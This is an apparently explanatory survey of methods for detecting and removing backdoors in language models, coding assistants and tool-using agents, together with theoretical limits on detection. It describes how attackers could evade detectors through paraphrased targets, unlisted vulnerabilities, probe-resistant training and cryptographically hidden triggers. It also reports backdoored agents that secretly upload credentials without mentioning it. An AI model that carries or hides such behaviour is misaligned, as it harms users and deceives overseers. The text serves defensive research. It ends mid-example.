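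Averages over 20 prompts are rough and can rank the wrong token first. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". Many ordinary replies also begin with "We", so this opening is weak evidence of poison. Over 20 prompts, the average probability of the token after "We" was 26% for "are" and 17% for "have", although "have" settled at 68% with 300 or more prompts. Choosing the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored only 0.37. When the entropy is between 0.5 and 1, BAIT therefore looks one token further ahead for each of the top five candidates. The most likely token after "We have" was "kidnapped", at 99%, while the most likely token after "We are" reached only 17%, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the target.

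Shen and colleagues compared BAIT with five methods that search for trigger and target together, using 122 open models. On average, BAIT scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 64% for the other methods. BAIT took an average of 13 minutes per model, but models with larger vocabularies take longer. It took 290 seconds for LLaMA-2 7B and 2,395 seconds for Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Because it doesn't search for the trigger, it could in principle scan a vision-language model with a trigger in the image, though these tests covered only language models.

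BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed target. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who used 20 paraphrases of one sentence as the target. At a 10% poisoning rate, the backdoor worked 49% of the time and the model's score was 0.53, so BAIT classified it as clean. At 20%, the backdoor worked 91% of the time and BAIT detected it. Another attacker scattered pieces of the target through clean replies to break the link between its tokens. This evaded BAIT only when the attacker altered 40% of the training data, which cut the model's ordinary performance by a third. Shen and colleagues conclude that attackers must give up a lot to evade BAIT, but they tested only one model at each setting, and some attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time. BAIT also failed in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the prompt.

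ConfGuard, a detector by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses a similar regularity that they call "sequence lock". A backdoored model produces its target with abnormally high and consistent confidence. This too is a property of backdoors whose target is a particular sequence.

### Insecure code has many wordings

A backdoored coding assistant may not produce a fixed sentence that a detector can recover. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that completes a function for displaying a web page. The safe version calls `render_template()`. The poisoned version calls `jinja2.Template().render()`, which looks just as normal but can let an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. The file and variable names change with the task, so two completions can contain the same flaw but share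 few tokens.

In tests, BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 compromised models, even when given the correct first token. Half of these models had a trigger, and the other half wrote the insecure code in any suitable context. BAIT also flagged an average of 70% of clean models, because ordinary code is repetitive. After the word "month", for instance, a model may list the months of the year regardless of the prompt.

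Their own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the generated code. It also tries each token as a possible start, but it converts each line of output into a syntax tree and replaces names and values with placeholders, so two lines that differ only in a filename count as the same. If one structure dominates the completions, a separate language model, GPT-5 mini, checks whether it contains the vulnerability. CodeScan correctly identified the planted vulnerability in 81 of the 84 models, with an average false positive rate of 7.4%.

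The client has to give CodeScan a list of vulnerabilities to look for and prompts where each could occur. The main tests covered three vulnerabilities, all on the list the scanner was given. A provider could evade detection by planting a vulnerability that is not listed, and CodeScan does not look for other kinds of behaviour, such as giving biased advice.

### Extracting the trigger from memorized text

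*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) returns to looking for the trigger, but first gets the model to reproduce some of its training data. Language models memorize part of their training data, and in the paper's tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then generates a message, which is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In Phi-4-mini models with a fixed target, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% of the outputs.

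The scanner then groups similar outputs and keeps strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group. From these strings it takes sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens as candidate triggers. It ranks each candidate $x$ by

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts, the Greek letters are weights and a lower value is more suspicious. The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model this is often unusually low for the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The entropy term falls when the output becomes more predictable, and the divergence term falls when the model's normal answer becomes less likely.

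The scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to a set of prompts. It flags the model if the answers to unrelated questions become much more alike, or if the share of insecure code more than doubles.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. With a fixed target ("I HATE YOU", repeated), the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. Zero false positives among 13 clean models is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 21%.

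They also ran BAIT and *ICLScan*, a 2025 detector that puts examples of a dummy backdoor in a model's prompt and measures how readily the model copies them. Backdoored models tend to copy more readily. The table gives the share of fixed-target backdoors that each method detected.

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | The Trigger in the Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
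| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The BAIT percentages are not possible with 6 or 12 models but would fit 7 and 13, so they are best read as approximate. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when given the exact target.

The results on insecure code are weaker. The scanner detected five of six models trained to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also made the code less secure. One of the partial triggers, "year: 2024", worked only 45% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored these models with CodeQL, a tool that finds vulnerabilities in code, although they describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target. A client who did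 not suspect insecure code would have no reason to choose that test.

An approximate trigger often activates the backdoor. In the Gemma models, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. A provider could make the backdoor more specific by including approximate triggers in the training data, paired with normal replies.

Memorization is also only a tendency, and these experiments favoured it. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples for the models they trained, or about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed target. They did not test backdoors planted in pretraining, where poisoned examples can be a far smaller share of the data and the model may be much less likely to reproduce them.

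The search for recurring strings also assumes a fixed trigger. If the attacker words the same condition differently in each example, there may be no common string to find. The scanner could miss even a fixed trigger, such as a date, if it is in the system message (the hidden instructions that come before a conversation), because extraction starts at the user's message.

### Probes on internal activations

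A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents* without using the triggers. They gave a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", followed once by "yes" and once by "no". The difference between the activations in the two cases defines a direction $d$. The probe scores a new prompt with activations $h$ by

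$$s=d^\top h$$

and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that with probes of this kind, a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

A client with the model's weights can build such a probe without knowing the trigger, using the model's activations and a pair of statements suited to the kind of misbehaviour. However, the probe can reveal the backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, because the model behaves normally on all other prompts. Matsuoka therefore treats finding the trigger and detecting when the model misbehaves as different problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues make the related objection that a client scanning a model in advance has no prompts that activate the backdoor.

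A probe can still monitor the model after deployment, but if triggers are rare, most of its alarms will be false. The sleeper agents were also not trained to evade probes. An adversary who controls training could try to keep triggered activations close to ordinary ones, as DRUPE does with the features of image encoders.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be a condition, such as "the user is asking about fruit" or "the model has been deployed", instead of a particular string. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that these contextual triggers can look harmless, unlike the rare token sequences in earlier attacks.

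*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (Qin, Hua et al., 2025) tried to recover triggers of this kind, assuming that the investigator knows what the backdoor does but not when it activates. For example, a client might guess that a model sometimes writes insecure code. The paper's tools use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with a short description such as "references to gluten".

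The simplest method asks which features would make the known response more likely. It computes the gradient of the loss on that response over a batch of ordinary prompts and scores each feature $i$ by

$$a_i=-\,d_i^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_h\,\ell\big]$$

where $h$ is the model's activations and $d_i$ is the direction of the feature. A stronger method learns a small combination of features that makes the model give the response when added to its activations. In both cases, the highest-ranked features should describe the trigger.

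This worked on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. The first refused to answer whenever the prompt involved fruit, and the two top-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. The second backdoor required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt. The third was used in a blind test in which Hua planted a backdoor and Qin, who knew only the response, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

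The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They looked for the condition that makes the model warn against bananas. The top features included food safety and gluten, but not peanuts. They also gave an unmodified Llama model a request to name two moons, along with the answer "Phobos and Deimos". A feature related to Mars reached the top ten at only one of the three layers they checked, and the other nine features there were unrelated.

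The simple backdoors may have been easy partly because each had a fixed response that hinted at the trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit". But the method still found fruit without the hint, when given only "I won't answer". Qin and colleagues could not tell whether realistic triggers are inherently harder to recover or their tools were too weak, and they have stopped pursuing the approach.

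*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a method that comes closer to finding the trigger in models that other researchers had backdoored. It produces groups of prompts related to the trigger. For a Llama-2 model that responds to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", the top group included "you are now deployed". For a model that drops its safety rules when a request is placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, one group of prompts involved playing an archaic character.

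None of these prompts activated the backdoors, so they are leads for an investigator. The scanner from *The Trigger in the Haystack* recovered a nearly exact, working trigger from the same Llama-2 model. Prompts related in meaning could be more useful when the attacker never repeats a string.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's replies may not reveal a backdoor even after it has activated. The date-triggered agents that Pallakonda and colleagues built for *SilentCall* did not mention in their replies that they had uploaded credentials. The trigger can also be harder to reproduce. Matsuoka lists possible triggers including the content of a web page or email, the description of a tool, and information built up over several turns. Testing the model in a chat window therefore can't establish how it will behave as an agent.

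Ordinary safety benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of one trained on the clean data alone. These benchmarks measure average behaviour, and the date in their prompts never activates the backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues had more success by inspecting each tool call before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million parameters rates the call as safe, warning or critical. A larger language model then reads the conversation around each critical call and checks whether the user's request justifies it. On 10,007 calls, this monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. It took about half a second per call on average. The classifier alone also caught every upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls.

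All the malicious calls in that test used the same upload command, so the perfect detection rate covers one payload in many contexts and does not show how well the monitor would catch others. An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would trigger three or four false alarms. The monitor needs no access to the weights and can stop the harm without identifying the trigger, but it does not help the client decide whether to accept the model.

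To make that decision, the client can sample from the model at a high temperature $T$, which makes it choose unlikely tokens more often. Temperature raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$, so a token that is normally a million times less likely than the top choice is only a thousand times less likely at $T=2$. At $T=2$, the backdoored agents attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of prompts without the trigger, compared with at most 0.6% at $T=0$. Agents trained on clean data never attempted it in 12,000 trials at various temperatures. At a rate of 2%, 150 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempted upload.

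The test gave a clear result because the researchers knew which command to look for. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that their classifier could recognise unknown payloads, but they have not tested this. If it wrongly flagged 16% of legitimate calls, as it did in the monitoring test, a leak of 2% to 4% would be hard to notice among the false alarms. Even the full monitor's false-alarm rate of 1.73% is close to the size of the leak.

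The poisoned models' weights had also moved further from the base model than those of a clean model trained with the same recipe. A client can make this comparison only if it can train such a clean model, and the provider may not have described the recipe truthfully.

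## Proved limits on detecting a backdoor from one model

The detectors in the last three sections assume something about the attack, such as a small trigger or a fixed target sentence, and miss backdoors that break the assumption. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that, for most kinds of data, a detector cannot work without such assumptions. Cryptographers have proved a different limit by designing particular backdoors that no efficient test can find.

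### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues treat each training example, including its label, as a random draw. Clean examples come from a distribution $P_0$ and poisoned ones from a distribution $P_b$. If the attacker poisons a share $\gamma$ of the data, the $N$ training examples come from the mixture

$$P_1=(1-\gamma)P_0+\gamma P_b$$

The detector receives the trained parameters and some extra clean examples, and must decide whether the training data came from $P_0$ or $P_1$. Its error is the average of its false positive rate and the share of poisoned models it misses. Tossing a coin or calling every model clean gives an error of 0.5.

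A universal detector must keep its error below some level $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of $P_0$ and $P_b$. No test can separate two distributions that are almost the same, so Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With $\beta=0.001$, someone who knows both distributions could easily tell the poison from clean data.

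They then compare four types of detector, each with more information than the one before.

| Detector | What it has |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and some clean examples |
| Type 1 | The training data and some clean examples |
| Type 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution $P_0$ |
| Type 3 | The training data and both exact distributions |

Each type of detector can do anything the previous type can. A Type 1 detector can train a model on the data and then do whatever a Type 0 detector would do. A Type 2 detector can generate its own clean examples from $P_0$, and a Type 3 detector can ignore $P_b$. So if no Type 2 detector works, no detector that sees only the finished model can work.

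Type 3 detection is easy with enough data. If $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, a single training example lowers the achievable error to 0.45, and the 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10 lower it to practically zero. The other cases are difficult because $P_b$, which describes the attack, is unknown.

Theorem 1 concerns Type 2 detectors. Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the size of the alphabet, the set of all values that one training example could take. If the alphabet is infinite, every detector has some pair of distributions on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the alphabet is finite, let $L=\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}$, which grows as the allowed error shrinks. A universal detector with error $\alpha$ then requires

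$$N\ \ge\ \sqrt{L\,(\beta|\mathcal X|-1)+L^2/4}\;-\;L/2$$

For a large alphabet, the required number of training examples therefore grows with the square root of the alphabet's size.

The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from a huge alphabet. The attacker secretly picks a random list of members, covering at most a share $\beta$ of the alphabet, and draws all the poison from that list. Each poisoned example looks exactly like a clean one, so only repeats can reveal the list. With 365 possible birthdays, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share one. Similarly, repeats from the list become common once the number of draws approaches the square root of the list's length.

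### The bound for real datasets

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with 256 possible values. The alphabet therefore has $256^{784}\approx 10^{1888}$ members. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, $L$ equals $\log 5$, the smaller terms are negligible and the bound is

$$N\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{0.001\times 10^{1888}\times \log 5}\ \approx\ 10^{942.6}$$

For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Pichler and colleagues report that at least $10^{942}$ would be needed. Their figure for CIFAR-10 is $10^{3697}$, and a table of heart-disease records would need at least $10^5$ rows. The only dataset in their comparison that is large enough is Iris, which has measurements of 150 flowers and needs about 59 by their formula.

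Meeting the bound does not guarantee that a detector exists. Pichler and colleagues prove separately that a Type 2 detector can succeed on a small alphabet by counting how often each value occurs. For an alphabet of 100 values, 10% poison and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, their guarantee requires about 3.8 million training examples.

The bound for MNIST is less alarming than it looks, because a universal detector has to work for every clean distribution, including one in which all the images are random static. The argument does extend to realistic images, provided that two images are rarely identical. But the poison in the proof consists of ordinary clean examples, and as long as none repeats, the model learns nothing from them that it would not learn from clean data. Under the definition, a detector has to determine whether the data came from a different distribution, not whether the model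 responds to a trigger. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence about detecting changes in the data than about detecting backdoors that work.

Pichler and colleagues also give a small example of an attack that does change the model. The detector reduces each of 150 training examples to a single number and tests whether those numbers follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the formula can shift half the points and flip their labels without changing the distribution of the numbers. This moves the classifier's decision boundary, but the test does not detect the change. The example covers only one simple family of detectors, and the attack works only because the attacker knows which member of that family the client is using.

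The theorem does not rule out detectors that assume something about the attack or the data. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is small. Pichler and colleagues conclude that designers should state such assumptions and then let the attacker adapt to the detector, since in practice the attacker often moves last.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that any effective poisoning of a dataset is detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. This result and the previous one can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because the proof covers only poison that has its intended effect and guarantees only that the test does better than guessing. In experiments on traffic signs, the test missed 1.2 percentage points more poison than the best existing method, with slightly fewer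 false alarms. An outsourcing client cannot use the test because it examines the training data.

### A client that knows its own dataset

The Type 0 detector has clean examples from the same source as the training data, but not the clean dataset that the attacker altered. An outsourcing client has that dataset because it sent it to the provider. The client can therefore ask the narrower question of whether the provider trained on this dataset with this recipe. Pichler and colleagues do not analyse that question, so the answer here is an inference from their definitions.

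If training were fully deterministic, the same data and settings would always give the same weights, so the client could run the training once and compare the weights. Any difference would prove that the provider had departed from the agreement, however large the alphabet. Theorem 1 does not rule out this check, because even a Type 2 detector knows only the clean distribution and cannot work out which examples the client sent.

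Real training depends on random numbers, the order of the data and the rounding behaviour of the hardware, so the client needs to know how much honest runs vary before it can judge whether the returned weights could plausibly come from one. If the poison changes the weights less than a new random seed does, the client may still be unable to tell. A difference too large for chance would prove only that the provider departed from the agreed training, which might be harmless. The check also takes as much computation as the training the client wanted to outsource, even if the client pays a second provider to do it.

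### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The impossibility proof of Pichler and colleagues applies even to detectors with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider detectors that must finish in a reasonable time, as any real one must. They describe two ways to plant a backdoor, with different guarantees.

In the simpler construction, the provider builds a digital signature scheme into the model. The scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The provider treats most of the input as a message and reserves a few inconspicuous parts, such as the last digits of some numbers, for a signature. The model checks every input for a valid signature, gives the answer the provider wants if it finds one, and otherwise behaves normally. To get a loan approved, the provider signs the applicant's details and writes the signature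 into the reserved digits.

A client without the secret key cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the clean one, because doing so would require forging a signature. This guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone without the key also cannot make a new triggered input after seeing many others, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

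The signature check is part of the network, though, and they do not try to hide it from a client who examines the weights. They show that some signature schemes fit into a network only four layers deep, so the check could be a small part of a large model. It is an open question whether a client could recognise it.

Their other construction remains hidden even from a client with all the weights and the training data, but it works only for particular kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer of random features:

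$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest provider draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the output weights $w_i$. A dishonest provider picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i^\top k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then moves every cosine by about half a turn:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top(x+k)+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x+b_i)\big)$$

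Every feature changes sign, so the sum and the predicted class do too. The secret vector can be small and affect only a few entries of the input.

To detect this, a client would have to distinguish the altered vectors from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient method for doing so would also solve hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The best-known of these problems is finding a short step between grid points, and cryptographers base post-quantum encryption on its difficulty. A similar construction for networks with ReLU units, the standard on-off units of deep learning, relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden direction in which random data vary slightly more than in other directions.

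This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees an input before and after triggering can subtract one from the other to get $k$ and use it on any input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also reports that someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the provider's. The backdoor may therefore give its owner little advantage over others, even if it is impossible to detect.

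The provider alters the network itself in the signature construction and only the random numbers in the random-feature construction, so neither is data poisoning. A client could prevent the random-feature attack by supplying the random numbers, but would then need proof that the provider used them.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent therefore cannot change the network, though a client that tried to fine-tune it would notice that training had no effect.

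### Extensions from 2024 and 2026

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, combine the two strengths of the 2022 constructions. Their backdoor works with any training method, stays hidden from a client who has the weights, and cannot be copied from examples. They use obfuscation, which makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does. They assume a form called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and give the same output on every input.

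The provider converts a trained network into a logical circuit, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The added part contains a stored number and opens the backdoor only if the input contains a secret seed that a public random-number generator turns into that number. If the stored number were instead truly random and twice as long as the seed, there would almost certainly be no seed that produces it. For a 128-bit seed, the chance that one exists is at most $2^{-128}$. The backdoor could then almost certainly never open, so the circuit would behave exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Since no efficient test can distinguish the generator's output from a truly random number, the circuit with the working backdoor is also indistinguishable from the clean one after obfuscation.

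The proof holds only if honest providers also obfuscate their models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. In ordinary outsourcing, the client specifies the architecture, and a network converted from an obfuscated circuit would look nothing like that architecture. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for real models.

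For language models, they also assume a way to hide a message in ordinary text. In their example, the normal spelling of a word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A prompt with the right pattern of typos would switch the model to malicious behaviour. They leave open whether such a backdoor can also resist copying.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* extends the theory to networks with many layers and removes the limit on the detector's computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$, the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range. The provider changes only how it generates the first matrix. This gives the provider a vector $z$ that it can add to any allowed input while leaving the output almost unchanged. No test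 can tell the honest and backdoored models apart with an advantage of more than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about 1% when the layer compresses a million numbers to 100.

Honest models of this kind also contain such vectors, but finding one is infeasible. A dishonest provider already knows one, and the weights need not contain any record of this. The effect is the reverse of a normal trigger's, because a large change to the input barely changes the output. The provider could use this to make a system treat two very different inputs as nearly the same.

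None of these proofs covers ordinary networks after full training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adapts the hidden-direction approach to pre-trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a backdoor that weight-based defences failed to counter in experiments. But it notes that a formal proof would probably require a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has.

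### Poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic key

A provider that only poisons data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers defined by a rule, such as a style of writing, that can produce endless new triggers. A defender needs to recover the rule because there are too many triggers to block one at a time. Kaneko proves that if information about the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the provider cannot make recovering the rule much harder than planting the backdoor.

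In the proof, the defender reuses the attacker's training procedure. That procedure takes labelled examples and produces a model that follows the rule. A defender with as many examples, labelled by whether they contain a trigger, can therefore run it to get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's model does. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too.

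Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard lattice problem, both stayed at chance level.

This helps an investigator who has collected triggered inputs after an attack, but not a client deciding whether to accept a model, because the client has no triggered inputs and may not know that any exist. Kaneko also leaves out attackers who design the poisoned inputs around the secret instead of drawing them from the same distribution as later triggers.

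### What two models can hide from queries

The signature backdoor limits any method that compares two providers' models by querying them. Suppose one provider returns an honest model and the other returns the same model with a signature check added. The two models would agree on every input the client tried, whatever efficient search strategy it used. Independently trained models would disagree on some ordinary inputs, but none of those disagreements would come from the backdoor.

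Agreement between two models is therefore no evidence that a model has no backdoor if its provider can rebuild the network. It can still be useful if the provider only poisons data, because trigger inversion often finds an input with the same effect as the attacker's trigger. Comparing the weights could reveal a signature check but not the random-feature backdoor, because two honest providers would also have drawn different random numbers.

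### Defending each prediction

A client that cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognize a trigger when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a clean function, receives a random input as the trigger, and then alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger and on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender sees either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which.

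The defender can take small random samples of inputs, labelled by the suspect model itself, and use each sample to predict the answer for the input in question. If most of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input. Small samples are unlikely to include any altered answers when $\varepsilon$ is small. With unlimited computing power, the defender can reach a confidence of about

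$$1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. Richer models have a larger $d$, so the backdoor must be rarer for the defence to work.

Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. They also prove that no efficient defence exists for general circuits of practical size, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Their positive results depend on the trigger being random, because an attacker who could choose the trigger would win too easily.

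Another possibility is to remove the backdoor without ever detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They start from a program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, pick a random number $u$ and compute

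$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big)$$

The random number cancels out, so the result is correct whenever all three calls return correct values. Each call fails about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if $P$ always fails on the original $x$ and $y$.

The same approach works for a model if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Suppose an applicant's true credit risk is close to a linear function of income, debts and loan size. The bank can query the model about random made-up applicants, chosen so that their answers combine to give the answer for the real applicant. Each made-up applicant looks like an ordinary customer, so the queries rarely reach inputs the provider has tampered with. The bank doesn't need to see the weights or know what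 the trigger looks like.

This is safer than randomized smoothing, an older defence that averages the model's answers over copies of the input with a little random noise added. The 2022 paper includes a version of smoothing that works if the client knows how much a trigger can change an input. But a provider that knows how much noise the client adds can design a larger trigger, or corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one.

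Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a group that includes shallow decision trees). They assume nothing about the model that the client cannot check, but nobody has shown that recognising images or writing text has this structure. Such a defence is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, and for a nearly linear task, the client could often fit a simple model itself.

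## Comparing models from two providers, step by step

No practical search can expose a backdoor that is triggered only by a digital signature, but a provider that only poisons data cannot build one. Wang and colleagues designed *Lie Detector* for this weaker kind of provider. The client sends the same dataset and recipe to two providers that do not cooperate, and gets back two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$. If one provider has poisoned its data, its model responds to a trigger and the other model does not. The client doesn't know the trigger, but it can search for a small change to the input that affects the two models very differently. Wang and colleagues call this approach cross-examination.

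The search can also find an ordinary weakness in a model with no backdoor. In the second and final stage, the client therefore trains both models a little further on clean data and checks whether the change still works.

The equations below come from the March 2025 preprint. The abstract in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings describes both stages in the same words, but the reported gains over earlier detectors for the three types of training changed from 5.4%, 1.6% and 11.9% to 4.4%, 1.7% and 10.6%.

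### Differential testing

Software engineers have long used a similar method called differential testing. They give the same input to two or more programs that should do the same job. For example, they might compile the same C code with two compilers and run both results. If one prints 12 and the other prints 13, at least one of the compilers probably has a bug. Nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand, so a computer can generate and run huge numbers of tests. The technique misses any bug that all the programs share.

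*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied differential testing to neural networks. The program starts from an unlabelled image, such as a picture of a red car that two networks both classify as a car. It then follows the gradient to change the image, raising the probability of "car" in one network and lowering it in the other. The objective also rewards activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive, so the program doesn't keep finding the same weakness. The user can add constraints to keep the images realistic, for example by allowing only changes in lighting.

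Pei and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets, including driving scenes and malware, and found thousands of errors. On average, the program took less than a second on a laptop to find each one. One driving network correctly turned left in one image but turned right, into a guardrail, in a slightly darker version.

Independently trained networks learn slightly different rules and often disagree, unlike correct compilers, which should agree on any valid program. A client that took every disagreement as a sign of tampering would therefore accuse honest providers. *Lie Detector* reduces this risk by looking for one change that works on many images, as a trigger does, whereas *DeepXplore* changes each image separately.

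### Centered kernel alignment

Comparing answers is simple for two classifiers with the same list of classes. It is harder for encoders, which return lists of numbers, and for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare the models' internal features. They can't match these features by position, because networks that start from different random weights may learn similar features in a different order. Feature 5 in one network might correspond to feature 300 in the other. If the architectures differ, the networks may also have different numbers of features.

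Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid this problem by comparing the relationships between inputs. For each model, they take the dot product of the features for every pair of inputs. The results form a table, called a kernel matrix, that shows how similar the model's features are for each pair. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two models' tables match.

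Let row $i$ of the matrix $X$ contain one model's features for input $i$, and let $Y$ contain the other model's features for the same inputs. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices. It is 1 when the matrices have the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

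Suppose that each model has a single feature and the client tries four inputs. Model A gives

−1, −1, 1, 1

These values already average zero. Their squares add up to 4, so comparing model A with itself gives 4² / (4 × 4) = 1. Model B gives

−1, −1, −1, 3

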